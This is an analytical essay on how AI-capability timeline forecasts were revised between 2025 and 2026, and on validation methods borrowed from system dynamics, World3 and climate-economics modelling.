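The authors have a longer record for AGI, which they define here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are their overall medians:

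| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earliest figures are reconstructions from answers to slightly different questions. The reasons for these changes are also hard to recover. Lifland's median fell from 2050 to 2035 in the two years to mid-2024, and he says he has forgotten exactly why. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and credited the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, but added that events such as a slowdown in pretraining had probably made him receptive to it. Nobody can remove one reason from a person's thinking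 and see how the forecast changes, so this kind of test works properly only on the model.

### December 2025: five years later, mostly from new equations

The AI Futures Project published approximate sizes for the causes of its largest revision. With median parameters, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon method to December 2031 in the new model. The table sorts the causes into the four kinds.

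| Change | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New observation |
| Other parameter estimates, mostly about horizon growth | 0.4 years | New judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years | New structure |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | New judgement |
| Experiments now require compute as well as labour | 1 year | New structure |

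Changes to the model's equations account for about 60% of the delay, and new observations for about 12%. Some of this sorting is debatable, since a projection of slower compute growth may draw on recent data. But even if the whole year of delay from that projection were counted as new observation, the equations would still account for most of the delay. The share from new observations might also have been smaller with a different measure, because the authors looked only at 80% horizons, and Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at 50%.

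The two-year change in the third row has several causes. The old model left out diminishing returns to research, and its interpolation overstated AI's effect before the milestone. The coding error that titotal found explains about half of that overstatement, and the authors attribute the other half to their choice of a more optimistic method. Correcting the error and choosing a different curve both count as new structure here, but only the correction was clearly necessary.

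The size of the shift also depends on which old forecast you start from. The authors used the superexponential one because the new model's median parameters also give superexponential growth. If they had started from the old exponential forecast of September 2028, the delay would be 3.25 years, which is why they describe the shift as three to five years.

### April 2026: a new suite and a lower requirement

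Three months later the dates moved back towards the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four main reasons. The group switched to METR's January suite, a new measurement method, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are new observations. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is a new judgement prompted by an observation.

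The authors summarised all this as faster progress in agentic coding than they had expected. Much of the change in doubling time could have come from METR's new task suite instead. METR's estimate for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (about 5.4 months to 4.3) when it changed the tasks. That drop is roughly three-quarters the size of Kokotajlo's cut. The newer suite may well be better, in which case he was right to revise, but a better measurement of past progress doesn't show that progress has sped up.

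Opus 4.6 also affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, by supporting a faster trend and by lowering the requirement. This is legitimate if the system was more useful than its horizon suggested, but if he lowered the requirement because of the long horizon itself, he counted the same evidence twice.

Lifland's date moved about as far, although the update lists no cut in his requirement. This may be because his requirement was so high. It was around 125 work-years, more than 17 doublings from 1.5 hours, so in the small model, taking one month off each doubling brings the date forward by about 17 months. The same change in the trend moves a forecast more when the forecaster thinks the milestone is further away.

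In December, Kokotajlo had written down what would change his mind, which made these revisions easier to check. Continued fast growth in benchmarks would shorten his timelines, and so would revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026. If revenue only doubled or grew less than that, his timelines would lengthen. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. In April, he moved his forecast in the direction he had said such results would move it.

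### August 2026: a small net change

In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. A small net revision can result from large changes in opposite directions, and this one combined several. They corrected an approximation that had made the forecast date for the automated coder too early. Lifland assumed faster progress in research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. The authors also added two ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to programmers.

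They preferred coding uplift, and published a simple version of the method:

time to automated coder = log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 21 months, or about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. But a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, moves the date to spring 2030, and a current uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, moves it to September 2027. This structure makes the forecast depend less on a guessed threshold and more on the current uplift, which researchers can measure but have so far measured badly.

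Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him almost the same date, and took this as a reason to be more confident. But he guessed parameters for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

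### November 2026: one observation, and a model that had nearly ruled it out

The next revision came within three months, after METR's report on Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all of a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They said METR's report had influenced them more than any other single factor.

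To isolate its effect, they left the model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November. In those simulations, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the median moved later because the recent rise was less steep. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

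This comes close to changing only the observations, but the model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance, so the filtered date comes from a small and unusual group of runs. The authors also concluded that something in the model was wrong and began looking for the cause, so a later change to its structure may undo part of this revision.

The observation was partly a judgement, because METR guessed that 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Even with that share, the low end of METR's range implies an AI speedup of only about 1.2, which would have required a much smaller revision. Mother Jones quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much.

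The evidence behind the revision may also have been less new than it appeared. thezvi points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and argues that anyone who made a major update in November had previously misjudged the situation. On that view, part of the change was a new judgement about how far to trust Anthropic. The choice of company also matters. METR's report covers only Anthropic, while Naam's much less impressive picture of AI at work relies on data from OpenAI and Google, with little from Anthropic.

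In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered separately how the evidence affected each link in the feedback loop. He became much more confident that better AI supplies more research labour, because a moderate rise in capability had produced a large rise in labour. He changed his mind only a little about whether extra labour would soon run short of compute for experiments. He therefore updated strongly towards early automation of research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He also noted that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration cannot ignore it, because they must then conclude that progress has become easier for some other reason.

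A reason for changing a forecast is easiest to check when it gives the old and new values of a single quantity. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster attributes a past mistake to misjudging the ratio of AI's 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks to its horizon on METR's suite. He had expected about 4, and it now seems to be around 20.

### Whether the earlier ranges allowed for this

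The December 2025 revision reflects well on its authors, who looked for faults in their own model and published the effect of each correction. It also shows how uncertain the original model's structure was. If replacing the equations can move a date by three years with no new data, the range around the original date should have allowed for that.

The original time-horizon method gave some weight to such a late date. In a rough recalculation from Lifland's published inputs, between a tenth and a fifth of its simulations fall after December 2031, so the new date was probably inside the old 80% range, near the upper end. But those simulations were late because they drew slow doublings or a very long required horizon, and none included diminishing returns to research. The range was wide enough because the parameters were so uncertain. The authors' two methods had medians only 16 months apart,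 so comparing them gave little indication of how far new equations could move the date.

Lifland's overall forecast was closer to the repaired model's date than either method's was. His median was 2030, later than both methods' dates, because he expected unknown errors. The repaired model's date was about a year and a half later than his, and his allowance for errors covered at least half of the correction.

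In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. In the November revision, less than a year later, he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. An automated coder normally comes before a superhuman AI researcher, so this moved his central date for the coder close to his old 10th percentile.

Such a jump should be uncommon. If a forecaster with consistent beliefs gives an event probability p, the chance that this probability ever rises to q is at most p ÷ q. A 10% forecast should therefore rise to 50% at most one time in five. A series of jumps that size would prove that the range was too narrow, but a single one doesn't. Consistent forecasters also cannot predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Kokotajlo broke this rule in December, when he wrote that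 he expected his forecast to move somewhat earlier once more of his private information came in.

Forecasters can use their past revisions to widen the range of their next forecast. A change to the model's structure once moved the AI Futures date by about three years, so its forecasters could add random shifts of that size, in both directions, to each simulation. The size of the shifts would still be a judgement, but one based on a past revision.

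## How system dynamics tests its models, and what happened to World3

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's predicted dates moved later, far more because of new equations than new data. Readers therefore need ways to test a model's equations, even when there is little data to check them against. Researchers in system dynamics, a method for simulating companies, economies and ecosystems, have worked on such tests since the 1960s. The best-known system dynamics model, World3, has also been tested in public for much longer than any AI forecast.

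### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began system dynamics in the late 1950s. His models contain stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as a population, and flows, such as births and deaths, change it. When a stock affects its own flows, the two form a feedback loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when more people have more children. A balancing loop counteracts it, as when a manager with a full warehouse orders less. A computer calculates the flows from the current stocks, uses them to calculate the stocks a short time later in the simulation, and repeats this until the simulation ends.

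AI takeoff models have the same form. In the AI Futures Model, software efficiency is a stock, and research is the flow that increases it. More efficient software makes AI more capable, which speeds up research, but as software improves, further improvements become harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on which of these two loops is stronger, and nobody has directly measured the strength of either.

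Forrester thought modellers should include such unmeasured quantities whenever they matter. Leaving one out amounts to assuming its effect is zero, which he called "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". The MIT researcher John Sterman quotes this with approval in *All Models Are Wrong* (2002), but he also calls it "sloppy and lazy" for modellers to use the argument as a reason to ignore the numbers they do have.

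Forrester's argument resembles the AI Futures Project's defence of guessed parameters, but it overlooks that a guess can be further from the truth than zero, even if zero is certainly wrong. If the real effect is 1%, a guess of 10% introduces a larger error than leaving the variable out. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, describe a long dispute over this within the field. Geoff Coyle argued that putting numbers on several poorly understood relationships may do more harm than good, while Jack Homer and Rogelio Oliva held that simulation nearly always adds value, even with very uncertain data.

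### Confidence for a stated purpose

System dynamicists judge a model by its intended use. Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, defines validation as "establishing confidence in the usefulness of a model with respect to its purpose". On this view, no test can settle a model's validity once and for all. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that no test is fully objective. For example, an economist who tests whether a coefficient differs significantly from zero assumes that the equation has the right form and that the measurements contain no errors. If either assumption is false, the test can give the wrong answer.

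Critics called system dynamics unscientific because it had no formal, objective way to validate its models. Barlas and Carpenter (1987) trace 20 years of these complaints in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models*. They conclude that the critics relied on an older philosophy of science, in which facts alone can confirm or refute a theory. System dynamicists had sided with later philosophers, who thought that scientists judge theories by argument and against a background of other beliefs. Barlas and Carpenter still recommend quantitative tests, as evidence to use in those arguments.

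Another, more practical objection is that if validity depends on purpose, a modeller can excuse any poor result by saying the model was for something else. The definition allows this, but two rules limit it. The modeller has to state the purpose before seeing the results, and nobody may then use the model for anything else. Forrester and his colleague Peter Senge also meant their tests to be able to refute a model, according to a passage Balderstone quotes in *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models*.

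People who bear the consequences of errors tend to set stricter standards. Coyle and Exelby (1999) wrote *The Validation of Commercial System Dynamics Models* for consultants, whose clients may lose money or sue if a model is wrong. They define validation as becoming confident enough in a model to risk basing paid advice on it. They also treat some tests as compulsory, and consider a model that fails any of these invalid for any purpose, even if it passes many others.

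The stated purpose of an AI timelines model is usually to give a date, so errors in timing can't be excused as they could be in a study of general patterns of growth.

### Checking the structure first

Forrester and Senge published 17 tests in 1980. Barlas later put the main ones in the order a modeller should run them, and developed the scheme further in a widely used 1996 article.

| Stage | Test | What the modeller checks |
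|---|---|---|
| Structure | Structure and parameter verification | Every equation and constant corresponds to something in the real system |
| Structure | Dimensional consistency | Both sides of each equation have the same units, without invented scaling factors |
| Structure | Direct extreme conditions | Each equation gives a sensible value for extreme inputs |
| Behaviour produced by structure | Extreme conditions | The whole model behaves sensibly when inputs are extreme |
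| Behaviour produced by structure | Behaviour sensitivity | The real system would be as sensitive to a parameter as the model is |
| Behaviour produced by structure | Modified behaviour | The model reproduces what happened in a changed version of the system |
| Behaviour produced by structure | Boundary adequacy | The model includes every feedback that its purpose requires |
| Fit to data | Behaviour patterns | Trends, peaks and delays match the historical record |

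A modeller can do the structure tests without running a simulation, by comparing each equation with what people know about the system. Suppose an equation calculates research output by adding the number of programmers to the number of computer chips. The units don't match, so the modeller needs conversion factors, and each must have a real meaning, such as the output that one more programmer adds.

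This scrutiny is stricter than the kind a trend line faces. Barlas and Carpenter distinguish causal models, whose equations describe how a system works, from correlational ones, which only describe a pattern in its data. A single equation that contradicts a known causal relationship refutes a causal model, even if the model's output fits the data. The equations in a correlational model aren't meant to describe causes, so only its output matters. By this standard, one can judge METR's trend line by its forecasts alone, but each equation in the AI Futures Model needs its own justification.

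In the second stage, the modeller runs the simulation in situations where an error in the structure would be easy to see. Setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds was an extreme-condition test, and the AI 2027 model's superexponential curve failed it. Chinese developers, who have had less access to advanced chips than American ones, could provide a test of modified behaviour. A modeller could lower the supply of compute in the simulation, leave the other equations alone and see whether the slower progress matches the Chinese companies' record.

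If a model fails in either of these stages, Barlas wants the modeller to repair its structure rather than adjust its parameters until the problem disappears. Adjusting parameters is acceptable only in the last stage, once the modeller has good reasons to trust the equations.

### Why fit to data comes last

A model can produce the right output even if its structure is wrong. Coyle and Exelby quote Forrester's warning from 1961 that an "endless variety of invalid components" can give the same apparent behaviour. Barlas, in *Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws*, calls comparisons with historical data "weak" because they don't show whether a model produces the right behaviour for the right reasons. Fitting a model to the data before testing its structure can also hide faults in that structure.

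Even a correct model should miss many individual data points, because history includes strikes, wars and chance discoveries that modelers of long-term growth leave out on purpose. System dynamicists therefore compare patterns, such as the length of a cycle or the height of a peak. Standard significance tests don't help much with this comparison. They assume independent observations, whereas each value in a simulation depends on the one before. They are also designed to reject a hypothesis, so a test may find no difference between the model and reality simply because there were few data.

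These problems are worse for growth that happens only once. If a system repeats the same cycle many times, a modeller can compare average periods and amplitudes. For a single S-shaped rise or boom and bust, Barlas offers no general statistical tool and recommends comparing the main features of the curves on a graph. AI progress is a single rise, and its most important features haven't happened yet.

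Some modellers thought the field played down statistics too much. Sommer (1981), in *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, examined the objections of Forrester's group and argued for keeping statistical tests as one step among several. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, took the opposite side, arguing that a single-equation test measures how useful the data are, not whether a variable belongs in the model. For example, AI developers have increased their staff and computing power together, so a regression might find no separate effect of staff, although research would stop if everyone left. A modeller could accept both arguments by keeping staff in the model and giving their effect a wider range.

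In 1983 Sterman took a position between these two. He called historical fit a weak but necessary test, and wanted modellers to report it with proper statistics instead of showing two curves and asking whether they looked alike.

### Splitting an error into three parts

The statistics Sterman recommended come from the econometrician Henri Theil. The usual measure of misfit is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between simulated and actual values. Theil split it into three parts:

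mean squared error = (mS − mA)² + (sS − sA)² + 2(1 − r) × sS × sA

Here mS and mA are the means of the simulated and actual series, sS and sA are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. The first part is bias, which is large when the simulation is too high or too low on average. The second is unequal variation, which is large when one series rises or swings more steeply than the other. The third is unequal covariation, which is large when the series move up and down at different times. Dividing each part by the total gives its share of the error.

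In the following example, the true time horizon doubles every six months, and three simulations miss it in different ways. The errors are measured in doublings.

| Series | Horizon in hours | Mean squared error | Source of the whole error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | – | – |
| Simulation A | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1.0 | Bias |
| Simulation B | 0.5, 1.4, 4, 11.3, 32 | 0.5 | Unequal variation |
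| Simulation C | 2, 1, 4, 16, 8 | 0.8 | Unequal covariation |

A forecaster who chose the model with the smallest total error would choose simulation B, but it is the most dangerous to extrapolate because its horizon doubles 1.5 times as often as the real one. Five steps after the end of the record, simulation B's horizon would be 11 times as long as the real one, while simulation A's would still be only twice as long.

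Sterman applied the method to a large model of energy and the American economy, comparing about 30 years of simulated history with the data. The typical error for private investment was large, at 11.7%, but nearly 90% of the squared error was unequal covariation, because actual investment had fluctuated with the business cycle around the simulated trend. Only 2% was bias and 10% was unequal variation. The model was about growth over a century and deliberately left out the business cycle, so this error did not count against it.

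The share of energy that America imported showed the same pattern, but two other errors are harder to excuse. For the real price of energy, the typical error was 14%, and 58% of the squared error was bias, since the model missed much of the fall in prices before 1970. For net energy consumption, nearly two-thirds of the squared error was unequal variation. The model assumed that the energy system delivered a constant 80% of the energy it took in, but the real figure fell from 88% in 1950 to 70% in 1977. Sterman argued that neither error mattered for comparing policies, and that removing the price error would have required arbitrary adjustments. That may be right, but critics of "validity for a purpose" distrust this kind of defence, and the model is still unsuitable for forecasting energy prices.

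A model's parameters must also be estimated without the historical data used to test it. Sterman recommends estimating them from sources more detailed than the model's output, such as interviews, surveys and engineering data, so that the historical series can be kept for testing. His own parameters did not fully meet this standard, because some came from other economists' statistical estimates, which may have used the same decades of American history.

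### Four tests on the AI Futures Model

A reader can apply several of these tests to the AI Futures Model without running it.

**Dimensional consistency.** In the model's central equation, the growth rate of software efficiency equals research effort divided by software efficiency raised to the power β. A growth rate has the unit "per year", so the right-hand side must have it too. Software efficiency must therefore be a pure number, such as a multiple of its value on a chosen date, because a unit raised to the power 0.315 (Lifland's value for β) has no meaning. The equation passes the test if programmers and computing power, which both affect the rate of experiments, are also each given a conversion or a reference value.

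**Parameter meaning.** Most of the constants correspond to something real. One is how much better the best researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments. Somebody could measure this by asking researchers to rank proposed experiments whose results are known but unpublished. The required time horizon has no direct counterpart in reality, because no one has ever timed a person on a task of 125 work-years, Lifland's value in early 2026. The later method based on coding uplift avoids this problem.

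The model passes the extreme-conditions test for coding labour, because even an unlimited supply produces a finite speedup. Its central equation is less realistic at extreme levels of software efficiency. After a millionfold rise in efficiency, the same research effort produces growth about 78 times slower, but growth never stops. Real training has to use some computation, so efficiency must have a limit. The missing limit probably matters little for the date of the automated coder, but it could matter a great deal in the final stage, when AI improves itself far beyond human ability.

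**Boundary adequacy.** To check a model's boundary, system dynamicists sort variables into those the model calculates, those its authors supply from outside, and those they leave out. The AI Futures Model calculates coding labour, research taste and software efficiency. Its authors supply the future growth of compute and human staff. They leave out hardware automation, in which AI would help design and manufacture chips, and limits on training data.

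These choices leave out several feedback loops. A shortage of data would slow progress, while automated hardware would speed it up, mostly in the later stages. Supplying compute from outside the model also leaves out the loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute. Lifland partly corrects for data by moving his final date later by hand. But training uses up the stock of data, and AI-written text might refill it, so a shortage would affect fast and slow simulations differently. A single shift in the date can't represent that. The proper test is to add a rough version of each loop and see whether the forecast changes enough to matter. Until someone does this, the model's boundary is its weakest point under these four tests.

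### Why modellers skip most of the tests

System dynamicists often skip the tests their own field recommends. According to Coyle and Exelby, Scholl found in 1992 that practitioners seldom used many of Forrester and Senge's tests. Ten years later, *All Models Are Wrong* said that "many important tests are simply never done". Sterman found that modellers rarely test a model's boundary or its account of how people make decisions, though these usually affect the results more than the parameter values do.

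The length of the list may be part of the problem. George Richardson, a prominent system dynamicist, told Zagonel and Corbet he worried that 17 tests were so daunting that many people ran none. Zagonel and Corbet therefore sorted 24 tests by the kind of modelling they suit, from drawing diagrams to forecasting, so that modellers could choose the relevant ones. They were wary of a simple checklist because it might encourage people to tick as many boxes as possible with the least effort.

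Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005), in *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, measured what the full set costs. They ran 12 kinds of test on a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury, recorded the hours and rated the benefit of each. The work took about 96 hours. These are some of the results:

| Test | Hours | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 37 | Moderate |
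| Reproducing observed behaviour | 12 | High |
| Extreme conditions | 9 | High |
| Applying the model to a larger or smaller patient | 2 | High |
| Dimensional consistency | 1 | Moderate |
| Changing the size of the time step | Under 1 | High |

Sensitivity analysis took more than a third of the time, produced few insights and led to no changes in the model. The one-hour check of units, which the modellers had skipped when building the model, revealed missing conversion factors and constants with no real meaning. The ratings are subjective and come from one model that Wakeland had helped to build. Wakeland and Hoarfrost also changed only one parameter at a time, which makes sensitivity analysis less informative. Still, AI forecasters have mostly published sensitivity tests, and the quicker checks would take them an afternoon.

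### World3 and its standard run

In 1971 Forrester published *World Dynamics*, which described World2, a small model of the whole world. The Club of Rome, an international group of business people, scientists and officials, then supported a team at MIT under Dennis Meadows that built a larger version, World3. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented its results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold millions of copies.

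World3 simulates how population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, population and industry grow exponentially for most of the 20th century. As easily mined resources run out, industry must spend more of its capital on extracting what remains, until it can no longer replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output then falls, followed by the food production and medical care that depend on it. Population falls later. Because feedback is delayed, growth continues for years after it has become unsustainable, which makes the decline steep. When the team doubled the initial stock of resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

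The team said that these runs showed general patterns of behaviour, not exact predictions. But the graphs had dates along the bottom, and readers treated them as forecasts. The rule about purposes is supposed to prevent this mismatch between a model's stated purpose and its actual use.

### The Sussex critique

In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique of the model, edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. They found that the results depended heavily on a few pessimistic assumptions, above all about technology. Adding steady technical progress to enough parts of the model, at high enough rates, postponed the collapse indefinitely.

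A short calculation shows why the rate of progress matters so much. World3's authors assumed that resources in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by a fraction g each year, a supply that would last s years at constant use lasts

ln(1 + g × s) ÷ g

years. With growth of 4% a year, 250 years' supply lasts only 60 years. Doubling the supply adds just 16 years. But if technology cuts the resources needed for each unit of output by 2% a year, so that use grows by only about 2%, the original supply lasts 90 years. If use falls by 0.4% a year or more, it never runs out. The MIT team and the Sussex group could therefore use similar equations and reach opposite conclusions, because each had assumed a different rate of progress.

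In *A Response to Sussex*, the MIT team accused its critics of applying small-scale reasoning to a global problem. It also objected that they had offered no alternative model and had not specified the technical advances they were counting on. This was a fair complaint about assuming that everything improves by a steady percentage forever, but it did not justify the opposite assumption. Both sides needed to say how fast technology would improve.

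The later history of American oil shows how hard that is. In 2002 Sterman used it as an example of depletion overtaking technology. Production had peaked in 1970 and fallen ever since, despite big improvements in exploration and drilling and long periods of high prices. Hydraulic fracturing then reversed the decline, and production passed its old record in 2018. A forecaster in 2002 had more than 30 years of data in favour of depletion, but couldn't have told from them whether technology would catch up.

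### What running a model backwards can prove

Cole and his Sussex colleague Ray Curnow also ran the world models backwards from their starting date, and the results did not match earlier history. However, a backward run is a weaker test of these models than it appears.

Balancing loops make small errors shrink when a model runs forwards. If a stock of pollution loses 10% each year, an error in its starting value shrinks to about a third after ten years. If the same equation is run backwards, the error grows almost threefold in ten years and about a thousandfold in 70. So a model with many balancing loops can have correct equations and still produce an absurd past, because nobody knows its starting values precisely enough. A fairer test is to start the model at an earlier date and run it forwards.

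This defence doesn't apply to titotal's backcast of the AI 2027 model. In the model's equation, research speeds up as AI progresses, which is a reinforcing loop. Errors in a reinforcing loop grow when the model runs forwards and shrink when it runs backwards. The backcast was therefore less sensitive than the forecast to errors in the starting value, and the implausibly slow research it implied for 2022 came from the equation itself.

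### Measurement without data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a 1973 article, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in the model and wrote that Forrester had drawn none of them from data or empirical studies. He also found that Forrester's assumptions about population conflicted with statistics from different countries. When he allowed for technical progress and for people switching to other materials, the model's gloomy results changed.

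Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the population equations. He had compared the model's effect of income, with everything else held constant, to data from countries that also differed in food, crowding and pollution. They argued that the model agreed with his data when all of these changed together. If so, Nordhaus had not refuted that part of the model. But his main charge was that Forrester had not based the relationships on evidence to begin with, and agreement found after publication doesn't answer that. The charge applied less to World3, because its team documented the equations and sources in a long technical volume in 1974.

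Nordhaus's own later work shows that using data is not enough either. In the early 1990s he built DICE, an influential model of climate change and the economy. He used regression on annual data to estimate the share of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the air, and got 64%. *All Models Are Wrong* points out that the other 36% vanished from the model, as did any carbon that left the air later. Real carbon goes into plants and oceans, which fill up and return some of it. DICE therefore broke the law of conservation of matter, and Sterman reports that correcting this produced more warming from the same emissions. A later version, RICE, conserved carbon.

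Sterman was not neutral in this dispute, but anyone can check that DICE fails to account for some of the carbon. World2's feedback loops were plausible, but almost no measurements supported them. In DICE, an equation broke a law of physics even though its coefficient was measured, and a simple structure test would have revealed the error.

### Fifty years of comparisons

In 2008, Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, published the first detailed comparison of World3 with what happened, using data for 1970–2000. He examined three scenarios: the standard run, one with very rapid technical progress, and one in which society deliberately stabilised population and consumption. The standard run was closest to the data. In a 2014 update, he extended the data to 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

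Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison ranked the scenarios differently. She tested four from the 2004 edition of the model, including one with doubled resources, which Turner had not tested. The doubled-resources scenario and the one with rapid technical progress fitted best. The standard run was no longer among the two closest, and the stabilised world fitted worst, although often not by much. In both of the best-fitting scenarios, growth in industrial output and food production stops within about a decade of her study, but the doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse while the rapid-progress scenario has a milder decline.

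Nearly 50 years of data were not enough to tell a collapse from a moderate decline. Herrington notes that the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020. Until about then, they mostly show the same growth.

When two scenarios make such similar predictions, comparing them with data can provide only limited evidence for one over the other. Suppose they predict industrial output of 100 and 102, and the measurement has a standard error of 5. A measured value of exactly 102 is only 1.08 times as probable under the second scenario as under the first. If the scenarios later predict 100 and 120, a measurement of 120 is about 3,000 times as probable under the second. Collecting figures for every year before the scenarios diverge would help less than one might expect, because statistical agencies repeat the same errors from year to year.

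Three other features weaken the agreement as evidence. Some of World3's variables have no exact counterpart in official statistics, so researchers have to choose substitutes, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide for "persistent pollution". Its developers also updated the model between 1972 and 2004, when part of the record was already known. Any model of steady growth would have matched many of the same curves, so the comparison needs a simple baseline, such as a projection that continues the growth rates of the 1960s.

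In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the 2004 model by having a computer search for parameter values that brought the simulation closer to the data. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. The new version still showed overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

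This result shows that the collapse does not depend on the exact parameter values of 1972. But it isn't an independent test of the equations, because Nebel and colleagues kept them and used the historical data to choose the new parameters. If the model leaves out a way for technology or prices to prevent a collapse, recalibration can't add it.

Structure tests could help researchers distinguish between the scenarios without waiting for a collapse. In the standard run, the collapse depends on industry needing a rising share of its capital to obtain resources, while in the run with doubled resources it depends on how much pollution damages farming and health. Researchers can measure each link separately, and that evidence would help more than another decade of matching population curves would have before 2020.

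## How climate-policy, energy, technology-cost and agent-based modellers check assumptions

The argument over World3 depended on guesses that historical data could not confirm or refute. Modellers in other fields have faced the same difficulty, and AI forecasters could borrow four of their practices. Climate economists run competing models on the same inputs, and energy analysts can score decades of past projections. Researchers who study technology costs test one forecasting rule on dozens of cost histories, and ecologists reject simulations that fail to match several kinds of evidence at once.

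### Guesses that decide the price of carbon

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. Governments use some of them, including Nordhaus's DICE, to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2008 Nordhaus's work implied a cost of about $20 or less, while a 2007 review by the economist Nicholas Stern implied more than $200.

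In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Pindyck attributed this tenfold gap to the inputs. If Stern and Nordhaus had swapped assumptions, Stern would have found a low cost and Nordhaus a much higher one. Pindyck concluded that a modeller could get almost any desired result and that the models were "close to useless" for analysing policy.

One of the disputed inputs is the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. In the simplest version of these models it is

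discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is how much less people value welfare simply because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2 to match market data. The table assumes g is 2% a year and also includes the middle discount rate that a US government working group used.

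| Choice | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | 2% | $138,000 |
| US working group | 3% | $52,000 |
| Nordhaus | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The same future damage counts 29 times as much under Stern's discount rate as under Nordhaus's. Climate measurements can't settle which rate is right, because the disagreement is partly about what people owe to later generations. The required horizon in an AI model, however, has a true value that somebody may eventually discover.

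The damage function is closer to the AI case. It gives the share of economic output lost at each level of warming, and DICE uses

output with warming = output without warming ÷ (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius. According to Pindyck, neither theory nor data can supply the two coefficients. Modellers choose them so that losses are about 1–2% at 2°C and 2–4% at 3°C or 4°C, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC had taken that figure from a survey of several IAMs, so the models were partly confirming themselves.

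Two damage functions that agree at low temperatures can differ widely at high ones. The economist Martin Weitzman later proposed adding a much steeper term to a function like Nordhaus's. At 2°C both versions give a loss of about 1%, and at 3°C they differ by less than one percentage point, but at 6°C the original gives a loss of 8% and Weitzman's gives 50%. The choice between them matters most where there is no data, as with titotal's two curves for the time horizon.

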